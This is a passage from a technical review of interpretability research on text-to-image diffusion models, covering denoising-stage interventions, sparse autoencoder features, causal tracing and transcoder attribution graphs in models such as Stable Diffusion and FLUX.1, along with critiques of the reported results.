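Tinaz and colleagues used the same features to control where an object appears. To put a dog in the top-left quarter of the picture, they added the directions of the dog features to the bottleneck activations in that quarter and subtracted them everywhere else. They did this during either the first 40 per cent of the denoising process, the next 40 per cent or the last 20 per cent. They tested ten objects in all four quarters, using a segmentation program to check whether the object's centre was in the intended quarter. This would happen by chance 25 per cent of the time.

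They also tried to change the style by adding one feature's direction at every position. The features stood for a cartoon look, for sea and sand, and for paintings. Here an edit counted as a success if it made the picture's CLIP vector more similar to the target. LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference, shows how much the picture changed overall:

| Stage | Object in the right quarter | Successful style edits | LPIPS |
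|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Midway | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

(Their text swaps the early and late success rates for style; these are from the results table.)

In the early denoising steps, the intervention could still move the dog, but style edits rearranged the scene without producing the intended style. In the middle steps, the objects mostly stayed where they were, but the style could change. Late edits altered only small textures. The 78 per cent success rate for late style edits overstates their effect, because any increase in similarity counts as a success. The average increase was 0.006, compared with 0.021 in the middle steps.

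In one example, adding the "book" features to the top-left quarter of the image midway through denoising didn't move the large book, but it turned a teacup in that quarter into a book. So an object's position can be fixed while its category can still change, at least for a small object.

The comparison between the stages isn't quite fair, because the layout edits had a strength of 4,000 early, 400 midway and 1,000 late. Tinaz and colleagues needed a large value early, probably because the skip connections and the unprompted half of guidance bypass the edit. A midway edit ten times stronger might move more objects, or it might only ruin the picture, since the weaker one already caused distortions. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg provide independent support, since they also moved objects by editing activations in the first third of the steps.

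### Switching the prompt partway

*Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no access to activations. It starts with a neutral prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and at a chosen step replaces it with one that adds a concept, such as "a realistic photo of an old person". A vision-language model then judges whether the finished picture shows the concept. Repeating this for every step, with several seeds, gives the probability that a concept added at that step will appear in the picture. The researchers tested about 800 descriptions on Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL and 3.5, PixArt-α and FLUX.1.

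Weather, season, time of day and colour had to enter early in denoising, while a person's age or gender could enter around the middle. Unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, had to enter earlier than usual. The latest step at which a concept could enter could also change when the setting changed from outdoors to indoors. So the step at which the animal is fixed varies even within one model.

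Style was among the properties that had to enter the prompt early, but Tinaz and colleagues changed it most successfully in the middle steps by editing activations. A prompt acts through the denoiser's response to the text, which may be too weak by then to change the style, while an edit can change the activations much more. Tinaz and colleagues also used a looser test of success, which counts a small shift towards a cartoon look even though a vision-language model might not classify the picture as a cartoon. A failed prompt switch therefore shows only that the text can no longer change the property.

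Sammani and colleagues also tried the reverse, switching from the prompt with the concept to the neutral one, but found the results less stable and harder to interpret. A neutral prompt doesn't require the model to remove the concept, since an old person is still a person.

### Comparing steps and reading early signs

The same step number can correspond to different noise levels in different samplers. In Wang and Vastola's tests, the real trajectories left the linear prediction after about 9 steps for everyday objects and about 17 for faces. The face model took more steps but left the prediction at a higher noise level, 4.37 compared with 1.92. Expressing the step as a share of the run doesn't solve this, because samplers spread their steps differently over the noise levels. Sammani and colleagues found that concepts had to enter earlier in the flow-matching models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and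 FLUX.1, which might partly reflect a difference in how the steps were spread. Reporting $\sigma$ or $\bar\alpha_t$ alongside the step would help, though the effect of a given noise level also depends on the size of the picture, as the panda example showed.

A model that generates a picture in one step, such as SDXL Turbo, has no sequence of denoising steps to examine. Its layers still compute one after another, but their order does not correspond to the order of the denoising steps in Stable Diffusion. When a model uses four steps, each step covers a wide range of noise levels, so layout and style could be fixed in the same step.

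A feature of the image can also be predictable before it is fixed. Tinaz and colleagues could predict the layout to some extent at the first step, yet they could still move most objects during the early stage. *Rectify Then Diffuse* (2026) reports a similar result. At steps 5 and 10, the decoded latent is still mostly noise, but the attention maps already show roughly where two objects will go. Its method slightly alters the starting latent so that the two maps overlap less, and the unchanged sampler then draws the objects in a new arrangement.

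## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders

Tinaz and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders to move a dog to a chosen quarter of a picture. A sparse autoencoder is trained to find thousands of directions in the model's activations at once, and people try to name them afterwards.

### More concepts than units

Single units in neural networks are often active on seemingly unrelated inputs, as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes. The usual explanation is superposition, which Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) describe in *TIDE* as a network encoding more features than it has dimensions. Examining the entries of an activation vector one at a time, though simpler than using a sparse autoencoder, may therefore not reveal a unit specific to dogs.

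A vector of 1,280 numbers can represent only 1,280 directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more at nearly right angles. Any one position in a picture probably involves only a few of the things the model can draw, so directions that overlap slightly seldom interfere with one another. The drawback is that each unit takes part in many directions.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It turns an activation $h$ into a longer list of coefficients $s$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from them:

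$$s=\text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\right),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,s+b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices and both constant vectors to reduce

$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i |s_i|$$

The first term is small when the rebuilt activation is accurate, and the second when the coefficients are small and few.

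### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has only two units but has to represent dogs, hats and beaches. It can space three directions evenly around a circle, with dogs at (1, 0), hats at (−0.5, 0.87) and beaches at (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit has the same value for hats and beaches, and the second is zero for dogs but nonzero for both hats and beaches, so neither unit represents a single concept.

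A sparse autoencoder with these three directions in its dictionary, the same three as the rows of its encoder and no constants gives:

| Input | Activation | Products with dog, hat, beach | Coefficients | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| hat | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| beach | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | (−0.5, −0.87) |
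| dog in a hat | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |

The dictionary recovers a feature exactly when that feature is active alone. For a dog in a hat, it finds the right two features but at half the right strength. For a dog in a hat on a beach, the three directions add up to zero, so there is nothing to recover. The method therefore depends on few features being active at once.

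Training also has to find these directions in the first place, and accurate rebuilding alone isn't enough for that. Turn the dictionary by 60 degrees and double the encoder's weights, and the autoencoder still rebuilds the three single inputs exactly, but it now needs two features at full strength for each. The penalty is then $2\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$, so training prefers the original three directions. (This assumes that the dictionary vectors keep a fixed length. Otherwise training could avoid the penalty by lengthening the vectors and shrinking the coefficients.)

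The penalty also shrinks the coefficients of features that are present. With $\lambda=0.1$, the best coefficient for a single dog is 0.95 instead of 1, because lowering it slightly reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. Many recent autoencoders drop the penalty, keep the $k$ largest coefficients and set the rest to zero. In the example, $k=1$ would rule out the turned dictionary but also prevent the autoencoder from representing a dog in a hat.

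### Which activations to split

SDXL Turbo is a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one to four denoising steps. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary for each of the four blocks that most affected its pictures, out of the eleven that take in the prompt. They split what each block adds to the activations instead of the running total, so the features describe that block's own contribution. Each dictionary had 384 million vectors to learn from, one for every position in a 16 × 16 grid for each of 1.5 million captions. Their best dictionaries had 5,120 features, of which at most 160 could be active at one position. Anyone can browse more than 20,000 of the features in EPFL's *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*.

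The blocks have different roles, and Surkov and colleagues named three of them after composition, detail and style. To compare the blocks, they generated two pictures from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same phrase about a bunny. They then generated the bunny again, subtracting some of its features and adding some of the pig's. The result had visible traits of both animals. Over nine kinds of edit, features from the detail block were best at adding, removing or changing objects, and features from the style block were best at changing colour, background and style. They selected the 296 pairs by hand, keeping only those in which both pictures showed what the prompts described, so the test covers only prompts that the model already handles well.

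The dictionaries were learned from one-step generation, but they also reconstructed the activations of the four-step process and of the original Stable Diffusion XL with 20 steps. Under classifier-free guidance, if adding a feature changes the denoiser's prediction by $\delta$ both with and without the prompt, the guided prediction also changes by only $\delta$. Surkov and colleagues instead add the feature in the prompted run and subtract it in the unprompted run. If the effects are roughly linear, the guided prediction then changes by $(2w-1)\delta$, where $w$ is the guidance scale. At the usual scale of 7.5, this is $14\delta$.

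Sparse autoencoders can also split the text vectors. *SAEdit* (Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) trained a dictionary on the output of T5, compared prompts such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing", and kept the features that increased most. Adding these to the vector of a single word can make one person in a group laugh or grow older, with adjustable strength. The same edits worked in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 because both use T5. But these features come from the text encoder, so they can't show how the denoiser represents a laughing face, and *SAEdit* itself treats the diffusion model as a renderer.

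### How many features, and how many at once

Surkov and colleagues found that reconstruction improves steadily as the number of features increases and as more of them are active. However, having more active features can make the result harder to interpret. *RAIGen* (2026) uses a dictionary with several values of $k$, which lets researchers examine the same activation in coarser or finer detail.

Most of a large dictionary may also go unused. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) studied FLUX.1 Schnell, a variant that can generate a picture in one step. At first, more than 99 per cent of their features were dead, or almost never active, although the dictionary still explained over 60 per cent of the variance. Most of the variance in FLUX.1's activations lies along a few dozen directions, and minimising squared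 error favours reconstructing those first. (Gan and colleagues had a related problem when a few enormous entries made an ear look like grass.) Rescaling the activations to equal variance in every principal component reduced the dead features to under 30 per cent.

In *D-SCOPE*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 dictionaries on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. One dictionary explained 99.97 per cent of the variance while using only 1.5 per cent of its features. Subtracting the average activation before training usually brought more features into use. High explained variance therefore shows that a dictionary captures the largest differences between activations, which may have little to do with dogs or faces.

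### One dictionary for all steps, or one for each

Because Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each step, feature 12 at one step has no connection with feature 12 at another. TIDE uses a single dictionary that takes the step $t$ as an input and adjusts the activation $x$ before splitting it:

$$x_{\text{mod}}=x\,\left(1+\text{scale}(t)\right)+\text{shift}(t)$$

Huang and colleagues trained such dictionaries for the 28 blocks of PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer. On new pictures, adding information about the denoising step reduced the average squared error from 0.0126 to 0.0102, while the cosine similarity barely changed (0.962 against 0.964). Their dictionaries usually have 73,728 features, with 5 per cent active. If that is a share of the whole dictionary, about 3,700 features are active at once, compared with at most 160 in SDXL Turbo. That many active features would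 make good reconstruction easier, but each one may be less meaningful.

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, gave one dictionary the whole run. For each position at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5, they recorded the activation at six of the 50 steps. Much of each activation can be predicted from the one before, so they kept only the remainder:

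$$r_i=a_i-\left(W_i\,a_{i-1}+b_i\right)$$

The first activation and the five remainders form one long vector, and each feature has a time course across all six steps. In this dictionary, 64 per cent of the features had at least three-fifths of their change in a single transition between steps, compared with 4 per cent when the dictionary received the raw activations instead.

To check whether the features record when something happens, they switched the prompt during generation, for instance from a cat to a tiger, at one of four steps. A linear classifier then had to identify the step from the change in the features (25 per cent by guessing):

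| Dictionary | Correct step, all features | Correct step, five best features | Variance explained, activations | Variance explained, remainders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per step, on remainders | 63% | 42% | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Whole run, on remainders | 45% | 40% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Whole run, on raw activations | 31% | 33% | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| One shared by all steps | 35% | 32% | 0.53 | 0.20 |

Separate dictionaries have an advantage in the first column because each feature belongs to one step, so an active feature identifies the step. The whole-run dictionary on remainders is almost as good with five features, and it can also be used to follow one feature through the run. On a diffusion transformer, it identified the step in 80 per cent of cases using all features and 62 per cent using five, compared with 51 and 54 per cent for a dictionary modelled on TIDE. The gap with five features disappeared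 when Yeung and colleagues removed the overall size of the change from the comparison.

The last two columns show that the dictionaries trained on remainders describe changes better than those trained on raw activations, but describe the activations themselves less well. They would be better for finding out when a dog first appeared in the image, while a dictionary of raw activations would be better for identifying what is at a position now.

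### From strongest examples to a name

A trained dictionary is a numbered list of vectors, so people usually name a feature by looking at the pictures in which it is most active. Shabalin and colleagues automated this with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Given several pictures with the active regions painted blue, Gemini described what they had in common. It then judged from single pictures whether the description fitted. Their FLUX.1 dictionary had features for faces and hats, and the descriptions generally fitted its features better than they fitted single units.

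Adding a feature's direction during generation often produced the concept it was named for, but only if the prompt was already close to that concept. An anime-style feature changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect for "A person". Subtracting a feature could remove only small details. Steering is therefore a weak way to confirm a feature's name, because a failure may be due to the prompt.

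Huang and colleagues started instead from about 1,000 pictures that shared an element and looked for the features they activated. Pictures of eagles activated features for birds, flying and beaks, and the beak feature was active on the beak. The researchers take this as evidence that the model organises its knowledge in levels, from animals to their parts. The pictures activate features at both levels, but they don't show whether the model uses the beak feature to generate the bird. Huang and colleagues also show an edit that makes a person older.

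D-Scope finds a feature from a written description, without naming the features first. For each feature $i$, it takes the 64 image patches $P_{ij}$ with the highest activations $a_{ij}$, passes them through the image encoder $E$ of SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP, and averages the results:

$$v_i\propto\sum_{j=1}^{64}a_{ij}\,E(P_{ij})$$

The first candidate is the feature whose average is closest to the text vector for "red dress". This search often finds a dress feature instead of a red one, so Xu and colleagues subtract the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" before searching. On SANA-Sprint, edits then improved the match between the edited region and the description by an average of 0.0306, up from 0.0218 without the subtraction. On Nitro-1-PixArt, the average improvement rose less, from 0.0179 to 0.0199.

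For each of the 1,000 test cases, they used whichever steering strength gave the largest gain by the same measure. Even a meaningless direction could look useful under that rule, so it would help to know how a random feature scores. In one example, doubling the strength didn't improve the fit but nearly doubled the change elsewhere in the picture.

All of these methods except Huang and colleagues' depend on the examples that activate a feature most strongly. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *CASL* that this works less well for images than for text. A smile changes the mouth, cheeks and eyes together, so a feature with smiling faces as its top examples might stand for any of them. A feature could also be weakly active on many other things, which the top examples would not show. Shabalin and colleagues also used the strongest examples in their automatic scoring. They acknowledge that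 the program may pick up simple characteristics such as colour, and they cite work on language where sparse autoencoders found interpretable features in networks with random weights. An untrained FLUX.1 would therefore be a useful baseline, just as an untrained denoiser was for probes. Tinaz and colleagues used labels based on a broader sample than the strongest examples.

### Matching features to a smile

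In CASL, He et al. looked for the features that correspond to a chosen attribute. They used models that generate faces, dogs or churches without a text prompt. They trained a dictionary on the bottleneck activations, then trained a linear map from the features to a shift in those activations, using 1,000 photographs per attribute. CLIP guided the training of this map, as in Asyrp. CASL assigns an attribute the features with the largest weights in the map.

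To score an edit, He and colleagues apply classifiers for many labelled attributes before and after it. Their editing precision ratio is

$$\text{EPR}=\frac{\text{average change in the score for the target attribute}}{\text{average change in the scores for the other attributes}}$$

If an edit changes the smile score by 4 and the other scores by 1 on average, the ratio is 4. The table gives the ratio for edits with a single feature on 32 faces, and the accuracy of a linear classifier that has to detect the attribute from one or 16 of the assigned features (50 per cent by guessing):

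| Attribute | EPR, CASL | EPR, best of five other methods | Accuracy, 1 feature | Accuracy, 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 | 3.36 | 67.1% | 99.3% |
| Beard | 2.16 | 2.06 | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| Young | 1.82 | 1.69 | 65.5% | 85.5% |
| Blond hair | 1.39 | 1.30 | 67.7% | 93.8% |
| Big nose | 1.06 | 1.04 | 67.5% | 81.8% |

Only the lead for smiling is large. The other leads are at most 0.13, which is small compared with the ratio's spread across faces of about 0.6 to 1.2. For "big nose", a ratio of about 1 means that the nose score changed barely more than the average unrelated score.

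The ratio also uses only the size of a change, not its sign, so an edit that removed smiles could score as well as one that added them. Because it averages over the other attributes, one serious side effect, such as glasses making a face older, can be lost in the average with many small ones.

One feature detects a smile two-thirds of the time and 16 features detect it almost always, which suggests that the attribute is spread over several features even in a dictionary of 65,536. Yet editing with several features at once lowered the precision. (With 16 features, accuracy exceeds 93 per cent for only two of the five attributes in the results of He and colleagues, although they write that it does for all five.)

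The edits are weaker evidence about the features than they appear, because the shift comes from the linear map and not from the feature's own direction in the dictionary. A successful smile edit therefore does not show what the original feature contributes. For dogs, He and colleagues show examples of edits towards a puppy and a smiling dog, which have the same limitation.

### What the dictionary leaves out

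Even a good dictionary rebuilds only part of the activation. The best one in Yeung and colleagues' comparison explained 58 per cent of the variance with an average of 50 active features. To measure how the missing part affects pictures, Huang and colleagues replaced the original activations with rebuilt ones during generation. In PixArt-α, the Fréchet inception distance rose only from 7.30 to 7.45. But a score for giving objects the right colours fell from 0.688 to 0.647, and one for relations such as "holding" fell from 0.318 to 0.271. In FLUX.1, the distance hardly changed (10.09 to 10.13), while the colour score fell from 0.612 to 0.549.

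Pictures can therefore look as good as before but match their prompts less well, and the missing part seems to include some of the information about what belongs to what. The effect also depends heavily on which block's activations are rebuilt. In PixArt-α, rebuilding them at the fourth block lowered the score on complex prompts from 0.412 to 0.141, while rebuilding them at the last block lowered it only to 0.349.

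To steer the model, Surkov and colleagues add a feature's direction to the original activation instead of replacing the activation with its reconstruction. This preserves the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, $h-\hat h$. It doesn't help determine whether the model lacks a distinction that has no feature in the dictionary. If there is no feature for floppy ears, the information could still be in the remainder, and a probe trained on the remainder could check this.

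### Would a second run find the same features?

Critics of sparse autoencoders in language models also object that two training runs can produce different dictionaries. In the example of dogs, hats and beaches, the activations lie along three separate directions, so there is one best dictionary. If they were spread evenly around the circle, any rotation of the dictionary would be equally good, and the random starting weights would determine which one each run finds. Some properties of dogs, such as size or head angle, vary continuously like this. A dictionary has to divide them into a few directions, possibly with no natural place to do so.

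The image studies give little evidence of how serious this is. Yeung and colleagues trained one model per variant and list this as a limitation. Xu and colleagues trained 150 dictionaries but compared them by reconstruction, use of features and steering, which doesn't show whether the same features return. SDXL Turbo's dictionaries also work on Stable Diffusion XL, which suggests that the two models' activations are similar, but not that a second dictionary trained on the same model would find the same features. A direct test would take comparatively little compute. It would involve training the same dictionary from several random starts, matching each feature to the most similar one in the other runs, and relying only on those that recur.

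### Comparison with simple methods

Simple baselines have matched or beaten sparse autoencoders in several tests on language models. Xu and colleagues also cite SAEBench, in which better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve results on practical tasks. Researchers have tested this objection on image models more thoroughly than the one about repeated runs, and the results are mixed.

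Surkov and colleagues compared features with single units and with plain steering, which transfers the whole difference in activations inside the edited region. They report that features gave finer control over what moved from one picture to the other. For naming, Shabalin and colleagues tried a dictionary that needs no gradient training. They built it by adding actual activations that the existing dictionary rebuilt badly. Its features scored about as well as the sparse autoencoder's in the automatic test, and it generally rebuilt activations better than an autoencoder of similar size. By eye, though, its features tended to represent colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoder's tended to represent objects.

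D-Scope has the most detailed comparison. The table shows, for each generator, the gain in how well the edited region fits the description and, after the slash, the visual change outside it, both multiplied by 1,000. SANA is the slower model from which SANA-Sprint was derived. The first row uses the dictionary with the highest gain:

| Edit | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
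| One feature | 33 / 166 | 23 / 54 | 30 / 242 |
| Full difference in activations | 39 / 147 | 29 / 60 | 35 / 219 |
| New prompt | 38 / 393 | 36 / 290 | 39 / 421 |

On both SANA models, using the full difference in activations changed the target more than using one feature did, and disturbed the rest of the picture less. The comparison is unfair to D-Scope, which needs only a description, whereas the full difference requires the experimenter to first generate the desired picture and record its activations. But anyone who can generate that picture has little reason to use a single feature for the edit. The advantage of a feature is that a person can inspect its 64 strongest patches to see what kind of evidence led to its selection.

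The five methods compared with CASL don't include the simplest one for faces, the difference of averages that Haas and colleagues used to find a smile direction. Running CASL and this simpler method on the same faces, with the same classifiers, would show whether the dictionary improves on the simpler method.

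## Intervening on features to test what makes a dog appear

A feature that is active in every picture of a dog may not help produce the dog. It could respond to something that often appears with dogs, such as a lead, or represent the word "dog" in a form that later layers hardly use. Mazur and colleagues found an example of a representation that is hardly used in FLUX.1 Schnell, run with four denoising steps. Given the prompt "a room without a cat", the model usually draws a cat. A feature in its text stream that is active on the word "empty" is also active on "without" in this prompt, so the text stream represents the negation. But when the researchers amplified this feature and others like it, the number of pictures without a cat rose only from 7 to 10 out of 80. When they suppressed the features for "cat" instead, none of the 80 pictures contained a cat.

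Both groups of features fitted the prompt equally well, and only an intervention could tell them apart. An experimenter can remove something to test whether the model needs it, or put it back to test whether it is enough, given everything else that is present. The two tests can produce different results, which helps explain why researchers have located the same kind of knowledge sometimes in many layers and sometimes in very few.

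### Damaging the prompt and repairing one layer

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied a method called causal tracing to Stable Diffusion. Researchers had already used it to look for facts in language models. It needs three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model draws a caption such as "A photo of dog in beach", and the experimenter saves the activations.
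2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the lookup vector for "dog", so the picture no longer matches the caption.
3. In the restored run, the word is still corrupted, but the experimenter copies the saved activations of one layer into the model at every denoising step.

If the dog reappears, that layer carries enough information to produce it. Basu and colleagues measured whether the object had reappeared by the CLIP similarity between the new picture and the original caption. They tested each layer of the U-Net in turn, using 168 captions that placed everyday objects, including dogs, in seven locations.

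Many U-Net layers could restore the object, especially in the second half of the network. These layers differed partly from those that could restore style, colour or action. For example, the first self-attention layer could restore a style but not an object. The cross-attention layers mostly couldn't restore the object, which surprised the researchers because all information from the prompt enters through them.

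In the text encoder, restoring activations worked in only one place, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the object's name. This position may have an advantage in the test because whatever is restored there can still spread through eleven more layers to the end marker and its copies, while restoring activations near the end of the encoder comes too late for that.

Basu and colleagues then edited this one layer so that the name of a style or object had the effect of a more general phrase. The edit took less than a second and left the denoiser unchanged. In general, a model may still represent a concept that has been removed from its outputs.

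### Changing the prompt in a few layers

Only some models have this single place in the text encoder. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found it in Stable Diffusion 2.1 too, but not in Stable Diffusion XL, which has two text encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. In the U-Nets, about 5 per cent of Stable Diffusion XL's layers could restore what the noise had removed, while no layer in DeepFloyd had a strong effect.

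Their own method, LocoGen, gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest, instead of damaging the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing "Snoopy" to "a dog" in two of the 16 cross-attention layers was enough to remove Snoopy from the picture. In Stable Diffusion XL, objects depended on five of the 70 layers. Five people compared pictures made with and without such changes to objects, styles and facts, and confirmed the intended effect in 92.6 per cent of cases.

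The two results are compatible if a few cross-attention layers write most of the object's details into the image activations and many later layers pass them on. Restoring any one of the later layers would then bring the object back. Restoring a single cross-attention layer could fail because the neighbouring one would still receive the corrupted word.

The Snoopy experiment provides less evidence about how the model represents dogs in general. The two layers control what distinguishes Snoopy from an ordinary dog, but the other 14 layers still received the name of a cartoon dog and may have supplied much of what Snoopy shares with other dogs.

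Diffusion transformers also seem to have a few influential layers. In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3 on pairs of prompts with the same seed. They replaced one layer's output for the first prompt with its output for the second, then measured how similar the picture became to the second prompt's picture. A small set of layers had most of the influence on the gender and race of people shown in various occupations. Dogs may depend on other layers, since in DeepFloyd the controlling layers differed even between "the British Monarch" and "the President of the United States".

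A layer that controls the dog also controls the lawn, the light and everything else in the picture, so we have to intervene on something smaller than a layer to find out what it does for the dog in particular.

### Following a feature back to its sources

Mazur and colleagues developed DifFRACT to trace how features in one block of FLUX.1 lead to features in a later one. Each double-stream block has a joint attention step followed by two small networks called MLPs, one for the image and one for the text. The MLPs process each position separately and are non-linear, so the effect of changing one input feature depends on the rest of the input. Sparse autoencoders can find features before and after an MLP, but they don't show how the MLP computes the later features from the earlier ones.

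A transcoder does, because it replaces the MLP. Instead of rebuilding an activation, it predicts the MLP's output from its input $x$:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \text{MLP}(x)\approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

As in a sparse autoencoder, the entries of $z$ are the feature activations. Most are zero, and each active feature adds its own direction to the output. The researchers trained 32 transcoders with 49,152 features each, one for the image and one for the text in each of the first 16 blocks. Like TIDE's dictionaries, the transcoders depend on the denoising step. When all 32 replaced the original MLPs, the model generated images with the same general composition but different textures and small details. The final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to those from the original model.

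Differences of this size would make it hard to explain what the original model did. For each analysis, the researchers therefore pick one prompt and one denoising step, run the original model and build a replacement that matches it on this input:

- Each transcoder's output is corrected by the error it made on this input.
- The attention weights keep their recorded values, although the vectors they average can still change.
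- Each normalisation step divides by the recorded number instead of computing a new one.

As long as the same features stay active, everything in this replacement model is linear. The value of a chosen target feature before the ReLU, $h^*$, is then exactly a constant $b$ plus a sum of contributions:

$$h^*=b+\sum_s A_s,\qquad A_s=z_s\,w_s\ \text{ if } s \text{ is a feature}$$

Here $z_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature and $w_s$ is how much the target changes per unit of that activation, along all frozen paths between the two. The transcoders' errors, the prompt's vectors and the noisy latent also contribute to the sum.

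Suppose the target is a feature for cats and the prompt mentions a dog. In this invented example, a feature for pointed ears has an activation of 3 and a weight of 2, so it contributes 6. A feature for the word "dog" has an activation of 4 and a weight of −2, so it contributes −8. If everything else adds 1, the total is −1, and the ReLU sets the cat feature to zero. Without the "dog" feature, the total would be 7 and the cat feature would be active.

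An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. The program finds the sources of the target, then the sources of the most influential of those, and so on, tracing up to 1,000 features. This takes about 40 minutes on one Nvidia H100 processor. The program then merges copies of the same feature at different positions and removes weak connections, which leaves about 310 nodes for a typical image feature. People still have to work out what the graph means. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which builds similar graphs for models that take pictures as input, also relies on human experts for this.

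The replacement model matches FLUX.1 on the recorded input, but it could still mispredict the effect of a change. To check, Mazur and colleagues switched off influential features one at a time in the original model and measured the effect on other features. The median rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.69 for graphs of image features and 0.56 for graphs of text features. The graphs are therefore a useful source of hypotheses, each of which still needs to be tested.

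### Turning a dog into a cat

The graph of a cat feature in the image stream contained a text feature that was most active on the word "dog" and had many negative connections. The researchers suspected that this text feature keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. They tested this with 12 scenes, each described once with a dog and once with a cat, using three seeds per prompt. Three annotators judged the pictures without knowing which intervention had produced them.

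Each intervention multiplies a feature's activation by a fixed factor. A factor of 0 would switch the feature off, and a negative one makes it push in the opposite direction. The table calls the suspected feature the "cat suppressor":

| Prompt | Features changed | Factor | Result in 36 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat features | −60 | cat removed in 32 |
| dog | cat suppressor | −60 | no cats |
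| dog | dog features | −60 | dog removed in 29, cat in 1 |
| dog | dog features and cat suppressor | −20 and −30 | cat in 13 |

Removing the dog or reversing the suppressor alone almost never produced a cat, but doing both produced a cat in 36.1 per cent of the pictures. The 13 cats are better evidence than the 29 missing dogs, because many kinds of damage could remove a dog but few would replace it with a well-formed cat.

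The experiment doesn't fully isolate the suppressor's effect, as Mazur and colleagues acknowledge, because the combined intervention also used a weaker factor on the dog features, −20 instead of −60. The stronger factor may have removed the animal altogether, while the weaker one may have left an animal that could become a cat. Applying −20 to the dog features alone would show how many of the 13 cats depended on intervening on the suppressor.

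Reversing a feature that suppresses cats also encourages them, so the result shows that the model can draw a cat when this reversal is combined with weaker dog features. Testing whether ordinary pictures of dogs depend on suppressing cats requires setting the feature to 0 instead.

### A baseball bat without the baseball

A second experiment separated an object's rough shape from the details that identify it. Mazur and colleagues took two sets of five text features from the graph for "a baseball bat on a table". The concept features were active on the words "baseball bat", while the context features were active on related words, such as "batter" and "glove", but not on "baseball bat" itself. The context features had some of the strongest connections to the main concept feature, but a search for features active on the object's name would have missed them.

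The researchers multiplied each set by −15 for 16 prompts with three seeds each:

| Features suppressed | Shape kept, identity lost | Object replaced or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 27.1% | 45.8% |
| Context | 87.5% | 6.3% |

Suppressing the concept features could turn the bat into a ball, while suppressing the context features turned it into a plain wooden stick. Suppressing both sets left a recognisable bat in only one of 48 pictures.

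The 87.5 per cent figure depends heavily on who or what labels the pictures. When a vision-language model labelled the same ones, the figure was 37.5 per cent, because the model classed about half of the sticks as bats. That was still higher than the model's figure for the concept features. A bat that turns into a plain stick has also lost some of its shape, so the distinction between shape and identity isn't sharp.

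The same context features affect the ambiguous prompt "a bat". FLUX.1 drew the animal with all five seeds tested, but the graph also contained baseball features that contributed positively. Amplifying the context features by 30 produced the baseball meaning in 33 per cent of pictures across a set of ten prompts, and amplifying them by 100 raised this to 70 per cent. The baseball meaning had therefore reached the model's text stream even when it did not appear in the picture.

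### Is the graph better than simpler ways of choosing features?

It is easy to list the features that are active together with a concept, so the graph is worth building only if it finds better ones. Mazur and colleagues tested this on prompts such as "a white stop sign", for which FLUX.1 tends to draw the usual red sign. In the graph for an image feature that is active on red regions, text features on "stop sign" increased that feature's activation, and features for "white" decreased it.

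Every intervention in the comparison suppressed the red feature. All but one also suppressed three text features, chosen in different ways. The factor was always −80, and there were 240 pictures per row:

| Three additional features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| None, only the red feature | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
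| Largest difference from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

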